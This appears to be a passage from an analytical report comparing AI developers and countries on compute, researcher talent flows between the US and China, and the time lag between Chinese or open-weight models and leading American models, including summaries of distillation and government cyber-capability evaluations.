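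High interest rates add fairly little to the yearly cost of chips, because chips have to pay for themselves so quickly. Repaying a loan for $100 million of chips over four years costs about $30.5 million a year at 8.5% interest and $28.2 million at 5%. A bigger danger is that lenders refuse to lend at all. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* describes investors selling AI shares in the autumn of 2026 because they doubted that the spending would pay off soon enough. Even so, orders for Anthropic's shares came to nearly seven times the number on offer.

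Electricity is another limit that money can't quickly remove. OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, from 0.2 gigawatts to 0.6 and then 1.9. If capacity kept tripling each year, it would reach about 51 gigawatts by the end of 2028, nearly as much as all American data centres have now. OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so its computing power could grow faster than its electricity use.

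### Who uses the compute and who owns it

Epoch AI estimated how much compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025. The table gives each developer's share of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running then. Every share would be a third larger if the true total were 12 million.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
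| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 11% | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | at least 6% | An OpenAI memo and one large known site |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | about 4% | Its data centres in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | 1 to 2.5 million | 6% to 16% | A guess at its part of Google's chips |
| Meta's AI laboratory | about 1 million | about 6% | A guess at its part of Meta's chips |

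The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported. Epoch AI converted OpenAI's power capacity into H100-equivalents using Nvidia's chip specifications, and got a broadly similar answer from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16 billion. But the estimate would be up to 30% lower if OpenAI's disclosed capacity included power for cooling and other equipment, and perhaps 25% higher if it counted the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. The estimates for Google and Meta are much weaker because outsiders don't know how those companies divide their chips between frontier models and other uses.

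The five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

This rise may not continue for much longer. If the world's stock grew between fivefold and tenfold in that time, the five companies must have bought an average of 72% or 73% of the chips added. They would have to buy a larger part of the new chips for their share to rise far above 71%. Growing capital budgets might let them do that, but SpaceX and specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave are also buying heavily.

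OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so their shares of the world's compute can rise without a change in who owns the chips. A cloud company can move chips from one customer to another when a contract ends, or rent out some that it now uses itself. For a few years, the two developers' compute could keep growing much faster than the world's supply of chips as they take over compute that others use now.

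### Running out of other people's compute

An illustration from Epoch AI suggests roughly how long this could last. In it, two developers start with 20% of the world's compute. If their stock quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share after t years is 20% × (4/3)^t.

The table starts with a world stock of 100 units.

| Year | World stock | The two developers' stock | Their share of the stock | Their share of that year's additions |
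|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 95% |
| 6 | 72,900 | 81,920 | impossible | 126% |

The two developers would take 95% of the world's new compute in the fifth year, and in the sixth they would need more than chipmakers could produce. Everyone else's compute would grow 2.75-fold in the first year but by only 28% in the fifth. The developers would probably have to slow down well before then, because Google and Meta buy a large part of the world's chips and have their own models and advertising businesses to run, and many other users hold long contracts.

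The date depends heavily on how fast the world's stock grows. If it grew 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the two developers would reach 100% about 3.4 years after the end of 2025 instead of 5.6. That would move the date from 2031 to 2029.

They could keep quadrupling their compute after that only if the world's stock quadrupled too. Chips give only about 30% more computing for the same money each year, so Epoch AI calculates that the industry's spending would have to more than double annually. Even if spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or between 7% and 8% of the world's present output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

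By then, either developer could grow faster than the chip industry only by taking chips from the other. In 2025, a follower like Anthropic could catch up while the leader kept growing quickly, because there was plenty of compute for both to take over. With little left to take over, the leader could block a follower by renewing its own contracts early and paying more for each new data centre. The gap might then close more slowly than it has so far, even if the follower's sales were growing faster.

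## Career data: where AI researchers train, work and move

When chips and power are scarce, a developer can still gain on its rivals by hiring better researchers. Researchers are harder to track than money because nobody keeps a register of them, so analysts reconstruct their careers from published papers, university records and online profiles.

### How analysts count researchers

The best-known record of AI researchers' careers covers a sample of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a yearly machine-learning conference that accepts about a quarter of submissions. For each researcher, analysts look up where they earned their first degree, where they went to graduate school and where they work now. The Paulson Institute first did this for the 2019 conference, and *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the institute's think tank MacroPolo, repeated it for 2022. After MacroPolo closed,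 the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* continued the series with the 2025 conference.

The country of a researcher's first degree stands in for nationality, which can be misleading. Li Fei-Fei grew up in Sichuan but took her first degree at Princeton, so this method would count her as American. It can also be unclear which country should get credit for a researcher's work. He Kaiming was at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing when he and his colleagues wrote the most cited research paper of this century, as 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) recounts. An analyst could credit that paper to China, where he worked, or to the United States, where his employer is based. He now works at MIT and Google DeepMind.

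Other databases use broader definitions and get very different totals. 凤凰网 cites the data company Digital Science, which counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States. Zeki, another data company, counts people who have produced papers, datasets or models and finds 220,520 in the United States, almost 16 times Digital Science's figure. Part of China's lead in the Digital Science count comes from students, who make up 47% of researchers in China and about 30% in the West. Without students, China's ratio to the United States would fall from 3.6 to about 2.8.

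Professional profiles can show where people work after they stop publishing, but only if people keep them up to date. The Carnegie Endowment's study relied on such profiles for authors' education and employment, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. The study covers 10,280 of the conference's 25,677 authors. If people in one country are less likely to keep detailed profiles, the study will undercount them.

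### A lead of five to one disappears in six years

In 2019, 59% of the sampled NeurIPS authors worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). The table lists their figures for 2019 alongside the Carnegie Endowment's for the two later conferences.

| Conference | Working in US | Working in China | US ÷ China | First degree in US | First degree in China | Chinese graduates working in China |
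|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59% | 11% | 5.4 | 20% | 29% | 37% |
| 2022 | 46% | 27% | 1.7 | 20% | 46% | 57% |
| 2025 | 34% | 41% | 0.84 | 13% | 57% | 69% |

The 2019 sample had only 675 people, so the true ratio that year could have been from about 4 to 7. For 2022, Sheehan and Zhuang give 42% and 28%, a ratio of 1.5 instead of 1.7. Neither uncertainty is nearly large enough to explain the fall in the ratio between 2019 and 2022.

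The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) reached much the same result from a random sample of 600 papers by almost 4,000 researchers. Of the researchers at NeurIPS 2025, 51% had begun their careers in China, up from 29% in 2019, while the American share had fallen from about 20% to 12%. China had also passed the United States as the place where lead authors worked, by 2,152 to 1,810 in The Economist's chart. That 19% lead matches the one in Carnegie Endowment's count of all authors, which suggests that China's lead there was not due to Chinese papers listing more authors each.

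The number of people publishing at NeurIPS grew from 9,617 in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025. If the sampled authors are typical of the rest, the number working in the United States doubled, from about 4,500 to 8,800, while the number in China quadrupled, from about 2,600 to 10,400. The United States therefore lost its lead even though its own numbers were growing. At least 63% of the 2025 authors had no paper at the 2022 conference. New authors can thus outnumber established ones within three years, which makes countries' shares of published researchers much less stable than their shares of experienced ones.

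NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019 and 5,823 in 2025, so its authors are probably a less select group than they used to be. China may have gained more among good researchers than among the very best. In 2022, MacroPolo looked separately at roughly the top 2% of researchers and found the United States still far ahead.

Highly cited papers are another guide to the top of the field. American institutions contributed to 64 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2021 and 46 of those of 2024, according to Stanford HAI, while the Chinese count rose from 33 to 41. (A paper with authors in both countries counts for both.) The American lead on this measure also shrank quickly, with the ratio falling from 1.9 to 1.1.

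### Researchers who no longer publish

The largest gap in these records is unpublished work inside companies. The Economist notes that America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories, while Chinese developers release more of their models openly and may publish more. Chinese academics also often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. Google was the leading institution among NeurIPS authors in 2022, but by 2025 Peking University was. Google might have lost ground because it employed fewer of the best researchers or because it let them publish less.

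On the estimates above, China had about 1,600 more authors than the United States in 2025. Counting researchers of similar quality who had published nothing at the conference would close this gap if American companies employed about 1,600 more of them than there were in China. That seems quite possible. OpenAI credited 483 people with contributing to GPT-5 alone, although they included marketing and design staff, and several other American developers work at a similar scale.

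The trend is much harder to explain away. The United States would have needed about 9,000 more researchers than the 2025 records show to keep its 2022 ratio of 1.7, and some American researchers were already working in secret in 2022. It is therefore uncertain whether China has overtaken the United States in top researchers, but the American lead has almost certainly shrunk a great deal.

The staff of a single laboratory can also have very different backgrounds from conference authors. About 35% of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions had a first degree from China, but only 15% of the GPT-5 contributors had any Chinese degree. At Meta's "superintelligence lab", half of the researchers came from China, according to a leaked list. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised its rivals with its R1 model, and none of the core contributors held a degree from outside China. A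 country can evidently train a strong team by itself, even if most of its rivals recruit internationally.

### Keeping researchers while losing share

To see whether the falling American share reflected large numbers of Chinese researchers leaving the United States, Sheehan and Zhuang looked up the 100 people in the original 2019 sample who had taken a first degree in China and were working at American institutions at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three had moved elsewhere.

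That is an average retention of 97.7% a year. At that rate, half of the group would still be there after about 30 years. The group is so small that the true half-life could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 50 years. Even 18 years is long in an industry where a six-to-one revenue lead can disappear in 18 months.

This is consistent with the falling US share, because a share also depends on how many people arrive and how fast other countries' numbers grow. Hindustan Times gives the head counts behind the Carnegie Endowment's percentages, which make it possible to separate the causes. In both 2022 and 2025, about 90% of authors with American first degrees worked in the United States. But this group shrank from 20% of all authors in 2022 to 13% in 2025, so those working in the United States fell from about 18% of all authors to 12%. Researchers who had come to the United States after a first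 degree elsewhere fell from about 29% to 22%.

About half of the twelve-point fall in the American share came from training a smaller proportion of the world's researchers, and the other half from attracting a smaller proportion of researchers trained elsewhere. Hardly any came from Americans going abroad, so a government that concentrated on stopping researchers from leaving would be addressing the smallest part of the problem.

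China's gain also had two causes of about equal size, training more graduates and keeping a larger share of them. If it had kept only 57% of its graduates in 2025, as in 2022, those working at home would have made up 33% of all authors instead of 40%. The rest of the increase, from 26% to 33%, came from training more graduates. If retention had stayed at 57% and most of the additional emigrants had gone to the United States, the United States would probably still have been ahead.

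Chinese-trained researchers' share of the authors working in the United States nevertheless rose by four percentage points, Carnegie Endowment reports. A smaller proportion of them left China, but China trained so many more researchers that the number working abroad more than doubled between 2022 and 2025. The level of the US share is less certain. KrASIA cites a Paulson Institute figure of 38% for 2022, and a four-point rise would make it 42%, but The Economist's figure is 35%.

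Some evidence suggests that more people are returning. According to The Economist, 12% of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees were back in China in 2019, and 28% were in 2025. Sheehan and Zhuang found only ten departures from a group of 100, but they studied different people, leaving out anyone who had already returned by 2019. If 12% had returned by then and 10% of the remainder followed, about 21% would be back in China, which would account for more than half of the rise to 28%. The Economist also looked at a new set of authors each time and included people with degrees from countries other than the United States. Returners may also be more visible, since someone who takes a post at a Chinese university will probably keep publishing, while someone who joins an American AI company may stop.

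The ten who went to China were also unusually successful. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at some of the country's best universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and many American start-ups build on its Kimi models. The departure of a few researchers can be a much larger loss when measured by achievement, as it was when Soviet mathematicians emigrated in the 1990s.

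### The reported 89% fall in moves to the United States

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. It also reports that the country still has more AI talent than any other. These claims rest on data from Zeki, which identifies talent only outside China. The data therefore can't show whether the United States has more AI talent than China, or whether fewer researchers are moving between the two.

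The 89% may also refer to net flow (arrivals minus departures) rather than arrivals. The wording suggests arrivals, but Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* shows the claim beside a chart of net flows. A net flow can fall much faster than arrivals. Suppose 500 researchers arrive each month and 264 leave, for a net gain of 236. If arrivals drop to 290 and departures stay the same, the net gain drops to 26. That is an 89% fall in net flow, but only a 42% fall in arrivals.

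The American net flow fell 92%, from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These figures appear to be averages of monthly head counts, because the chart gives a twelve-month rolling average and all its figures for 2025 are multiples of one-twelfth. If so, the United States gained about 3,900 people in the peak year and still gained about 312 in 2025. Those gains equal nearly 2% and 0.14% of the 220,520 people in Zeki's data. Even a net flow of zero would not shrink the existing pool, but any growth would then have to come from within the United States.

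Part of the drop in the latest year could be due to reporting delays. Analysts who rely on published work often learn of a move only when the person publishes under a new affiliation, so they tend to miss some of the most recent moves. Stanford HAI's data show departures falling as well as arrivals, which could reflect either this delay or a real decline in movement. Movement had already begun to decline, with the proportion of NeurIPS authors working outside their home country falling from 55% in 2019 to 42% in 2022, according to MacroPolo. Until later data confirm it, the 80% drop in a single year is less certain than the longer decline.

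Much of the decline seems to involve India. Its net loss of researchers shrank as the American net gain did. Stanford HAI calls the two near mirror images, since the United States has been the main destination for Indian talent, and describes India as becoming a country that absorbs talent. But in Carnegie Endowment's data, only 10% of the 411 authors with Indian first degrees still worked in India, compared with about a fifth in MacroPolo's 2022 sample. Fewer Indian researchers may now be leaving each year, but most of the elite left long ago.

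The distinction between stocks and flows also applies to the American "net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025 reported in the Carnegie Endowment's study. This is the number of sampled authors who work in the United States minus the number who took their first degree there. It reflects moves made at any time since university, some of them decades ago, so it could remain large for years after new arrivals had stopped. As a share of the sample, it fell from about 27% in 2022 to 21% in 2025.

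### Visas, grants and exit bans

The American and Chinese governments have both been trying to change where researchers work. Since 2020 the United States has refused entry to some Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that it links to China's military. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. Cuts to research funding have discouraged other applicants.

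In September 2025 the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for H-1B work visas. The fee applied mainly to people hired from abroad, and government guidance exempted students in the country who switched to the visa after graduating. A frontier developer can easily afford the fee for a researcher it badly wants, but at a university it can exceed a postdoctoral researcher's yearly salary. The fee is therefore likely to harm the universities that train researchers more than the companies that compete for them. Some companies may also hire the same people in offices abroad, as happened after the visa cut of 2004.

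China has moved in the opposite direction. Its Qiming Plan offers returning researchers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), plus research grants and help with housing. The government has also introduced a visa for foreign scientists (The Straits Times, *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers*, 2026). So far, China has mainly attracted its own graduates. About 97% of the 2025 authors working in China earned their first degree there, compared with 34% of those working in the United States. There were 30 Chinese-trained authors in the United States for every American-trained author in China, down from 46 in 2022.

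Under new rules reported in InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), Beijing can also bar Chinese citizens from going abroad for months or years if they break export controls in ways that threaten the country's industrial or technological security. The rules might keep some researchers in China, but they could also make those already abroad more reluctant to return.

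It is hard to say how much of China's higher retention is due to these policies. The Carnegie Endowment thinks tighter American visa rules and better jobs in China's growing AI industry are likely causes. Damien Ma, who wrote the study with Binyi Yang, told an interviewer that pay in China had come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels, according to InfoCom.

The proportion of Chinese graduates working in China rose by 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, when the pandemic closed borders and the United States introduced its restrictions on Chinese graduate students. If closed borders had been the main reason, the proportion should have fallen after China reopened in 2023. It rose by another 12 points instead, which suggests that Chinese jobs had become more attractive. This is not conclusive, because someone who had to start a doctorate in China in 2021 might well still have been there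 in 2025.

The American restrictions and Chinese incentives introduced in 2025 came too late to explain much of the change, because most people who published that year had chosen their graduate school well before then. If these measures matter, their main effect will appear around 2030, when students now choosing between the two countries start to publish and look for permanent jobs. American policy could therefore be seriously damaging the country's future supply of talent while its retention of established researchers still looks excellent.

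### Moves between companies

Conference papers are a poor guide to who moves between frontier developers because these companies publish little, and national totals leave out moves within a country. Many of the 87 Chinese researchers who stayed in the United States have moved from universities into industry since 2019. Of the 87, 41 now work for American companies, more than half of them at seven of the largest technology companies. American companies are hiring some of their talent from the universities that train researchers, which could weaken the supply later, as the dismissals did in Germany.

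A company that is behind can gain experience quickly by recruiting a rival's staff, as Meta did in 2025 when it staffed its superintelligence laboratory partly with researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its competitors can do the same, so a new company whose main asset is a small group of well-known researchers can lose its position as quickly as it gained it. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab with several former colleagues, and within a year of its public launch two of her co-founders had returned to OpenAI.

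Departures from OpenAI helped create a strong rival, Anthropic, long before they did OpenAI any visible harm. Former OpenAI employees, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021. They presumably took a good deal of knowledge with them, but OpenAI kept what it knew and launched ChatGPT in 2022. About five years after its founding, Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue.

This knowledge alone does not explain Anthropic's rise. Anthropic also had a great deal of money and rented compute, and other companies founded by former employees of leading labs have achieved far less. Researchers usually choose when to leave and where to go, so the careers of AI founders are not a natural experiment that isolates the effect of knowledge.

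How much a departing researcher can take to a rival depends partly on how much the employer has already published. The method He Kaiming developed in Beijing spread into nearly every generative AI model because anyone could read about it, so rivals could use it without hiring him. Developers now disclose much less. In Stanford HAI's report, 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code. With less to learn from papers and code, a follower has more reason to recruit the people who did the work. They can still remember which experiments failed, even if confidentiality agreements stop them from taking documents.

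This knowledge probably loses its value within a few years as methods change, so a follower would have to keep hiring to keep up. A single employee can also take it to another country. Yao Shunyu, for example, left OpenAI for the Chinese company Tencent in 2025.

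## Model comparisons: how much of an input lead shows in the models

Rivals compete for chips, money and researchers to build better models, so a lead in these inputs matters only as far as it produces a lead in models. So far the American lead has done so only in part. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from December 2026, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, a higher figure than most estimates. If both countries tripled their stocks every year, a 16-fold lead would put China two and a half years behind in compute. But across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as the best American ones did only six and a half months earlier.

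### A score gap and a time lag

Researchers compare models either by the difference between their scores on one date or by how long the trailing side takes to match the leader's score. The two measures can give very different impressions of the same lead.

A well-known score gap comes from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the ranking in March 2026 with 1,503 points, while ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of the Chinese model's score, the figure Stanford HAI's AI Index gave for the American lead.

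The percentage figure for the American lead means very little, because only differences between Arena scores matter. If one model is d points ahead of another, voters should prefer it with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). A 39-point lead makes that probability 56%, whatever the two scores are. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would change none of these probabilities, but it would cut the American lead from 2.7% to 1.6%.

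A 56% preference can also hide a considerable difference in ability. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper version, about 56% of the time, although the mini model is quite a bit worse on some other tests. Many everyday questions are too easy to separate a very good model from a good one.

A 39-point gap is a lag of about four months if the top Arena score rises by ten points a month, and about eight months if it rises by five.

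Percentages are just as misleading on tests with a maximum score. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence reported that Chinese models trailed American ones by 3% on the LiveBench tests, down from 15% earlier in the year. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's model and 83.4 for Anthropic's. If the maximum is 100, DeepSeek's model lost 14% more points than Anthropic's. The following month, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of harder tests, and the best American one scored 65, a gap of 28%.

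A time lag avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the scale. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as a model's release date minus the date when the first proprietary model scored at least as well. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index. Its lag was 3.4 months, the time since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level, even though the best model available by June already scored 60.

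### Estimates of the lag in months

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By this measure, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range from four to fourteen. Epoch AI separately estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, have been four months behind the best closed models on average. An earlier estimate was three months.

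Open models have a shorter average lag than Chinese ones, even though the leading open models are mostly Chinese, partly because the two averages cover different periods. The lag also depends on whether an analyst measures it only on the day a model comes out. If a follower releases a model every five months, and each is four months behind when it comes out, the follower is nine months behind just before its next release and six and a half months behind on average.

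The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train for. The public tests underestimated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some of this difference may arise because people running the private tests often access Chinese models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

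Some of the most detailed comparisons concern hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave models 70 short cyber-security tasks, with five attempts at each (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Among open models, GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months behind.

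UK AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the frontier of hacking ability. UK AISI summarises the lag as four to seven months, but DeepSeek's lag on this test was evidently longer.

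The narrowing may also have been temporary. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The Chinese models in AISI's comparison had matched only older models. By October, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on the cyber version of ECI, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

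Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how much a model's position can vary between tasks. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). When the British and American institutes then tested its hacking ability, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

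The institutes also gave Kimi K3 known flaws in Chrome's software and asked it to write programs that exploited them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in an average of 20. The institutes called these results preliminary and did not estimate a lead in months from them. Even so, the coding result does not show that Moonshot had caught up in general.

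All these lags are measured between public releases. If an American company finishes a model and holds it back for six months, the measured lag gets shorter, although Chinese developers are no closer to building such a model.

### What a compute lead should be worth

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, Institute for Progress, 2026) estimates that the United States has about ten times China's compute, and that this gives it a lead of about eight months in models. It cites an American industry estimate that countering distillation (training on a rival's outputs) could add another seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers so closely. Both sets of figures imply that Chinese developers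 close about half of the gap they would otherwise face.

The formula for a time lag, ln R / ln G, gives a rough check on these figures. R is the ratio between the two sides' training compute. G has to be the yearly growth in "effective compute", which is the growth in training compute multiplied by the improvement in how efficiently developers use it. If training compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency improves threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold.

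| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag with a 10-fold disadvantage | Lag with a 16-fold disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 15 months | 19 months |
| 13-fold | 11 months | 13 months |
| 30-fold | 8 months | 10 months |
| 150-fold | 5.5 months | 6.6 months |

If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, a 16-fold disadvantage produces a lag of 13 months, close to ChinaTalk's figure. Halving that lag would mean reducing the disadvantage to its square root, fourfold, so distillation and other ways of following the leader would have to cut the compute needed by a factor of four. This seems plausible, since Epoch AI guessed from the results of distillation experiments that distillation could save several-fold.

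But nobody knows the growth rate with any precision. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates of efficiency gains nearly tenfold. One of the highest estimates comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that reached each level of capability using the least training compute. It finds that the compute needed for a given level halves every two months. If training compute also grew 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 150-fold, and a 16-fold disadvantage would put China only 6.6 months behind. That is almost exactly its actual lag, which would seem to leave nothing for distillation to explain.

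This conclusion would be circular, though. Some of the models that reached a given level with the least training compute probably did so by learning from a model that used more, and the usual estimates of training compute leave out the teacher model's share. MIRI's rate would then already include much of the benefit of following the leader. It is a reasonable guide to how quickly a follower can catch up, but not to how far behind the follower would be without help.

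The compute ratio is uncertain as well. Estimates of the ratio between the two countries run from about 7 to 16, but no company trains a model on a whole country's chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for o1, which R1 matched on some tests, but it calls the figure for o1 a speculative guess. Fist and colleagues think tighter export controls could raise the American compute advantage from 10-fold to well over 100-fold but would add only several months to the lead.

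The estimates of distillation's effect are not very independent either. Saif Khan, who co-wrote the report, is also the expert whom Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites as saying that the gap could almost double without distillation. American developers have a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic, for example, claims that closing the loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The claim that distillation recovers half of the lead is therefore a plausible guess with very little direct measurement to support it.

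### How followers learn from the leader's models

The value of distillation has grown because American developers have changed how they train models. They used to spend most of their compute on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Now they rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems repeatedly and learns from its successes. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pre-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute will have fallen from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026, while the share for later stages of training will have risen from 5% to 55%.

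Reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute because most attempts fail. A follower can train on the answers that the leader's finished model gives to the same problems, without spending compute on the failed attempts.

DeepSeek tested distillation with its own R1 model, using R1's answers to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The largest of these scored 94% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97%, but 62% on a set of hard science questions, against R1's 72%. The smallest scored 84% in mathematics, but its 34% in science was not much better than guessing. Distillation seems to pass on narrow skills with little compute, but it works less well for broad knowledge, especially when the new model is much smaller than the original. A shortage of chips therefore also limits what a follower can gain from distillation.

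American companies say that Chinese ones have been distilling their models on a large scale. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. In September 2026 Anthropic said that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. These figures depend on Anthropic's own judgement of which customers were distilling, and several Chinese laboratories dispute how much they rely on distillation. Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee the same month as Toner, accepted that the campaigns were serious but argued that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories had published real innovations of their own.

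Anthropic has been making distillation harder. It now charges for requests that its models refuse after detecting distillation, and says its measures have cut the data collected for distillation by 90% to 99%, though perhaps not permanently. Hindustan Times reports that this could cost it 5% to 7% of its revenue.

If distillation helps as much as its critics claim, the lag should now grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that it could reach nine months. But the United States also restricted Chinese companies' rental of chips abroad in November 2026, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases as a result. Because the two changes came within weeks of each other, it will be hard to tell which one caused any increase in the lag.

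### Other ways a compute lead loses its effect

ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" for everything a follower gains by staying close behind the leader, as a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. Followers read published methods, hire the leader's staff, and buy some of the same data and practice problems for reinforcement learning. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) also includes smuggled chips and espionage among the sources of "US-derived" capability.

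Even knowing that something is possible helps, because the follower can stop using compute on other approaches. OpenAI's o1 was the first "reasoning" model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. Several developers produced their own reasoning models within months of its release, sometimes with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

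Open weights make copying even easier. A company that downloads a trained model doesn't have to pay for pre-training and can use its compute to improve the model for its own purposes. DeepSeek's experiment with the Qwen models started from downloaded models.

The compute needed to reach any fixed level of capability keeps falling. Suppose a follower can afford a tenth of the leader's latest training run, and efficiency improves threefold a year. In about two years, the follower could train an equally good model on the same budget. The leader will have a better model by then, but the follower could still compete for customers who want a good, cheap one, and its model could pose the same security risks as the leader's did when it was new.

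### Why efficiency also helps the leader

Epoch AI doubts that these advantages make up for having a tenth of the compute. A more efficient method narrows the gap only if the follower gains more from it than the leader. If both get three times as much out of their chips, a tenfold lead in compute is still tenfold. American companies read Chinese papers and can study Chinese open-weight models, so each side can learn from the other.

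Some methods help companies with more compute the most. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, saves proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Finding such methods also takes compute, because a technique that works in a small model may fail in a large one. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more for experiments than for final training runs, even though they could presumably copy a lot from other companies. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

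The strongest argument for taking the compute lead seriously is that a country or company needs compute to run its models as well as to train them. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one. If China had an equally good model that took as much compute to run, the United States could still run nine times as many copies in its companies, armed forces and laboratories. As models take over more AI research, those extra copies might also produce better models sooner, and the time lag would grow even if the compute ratio stayed the same.

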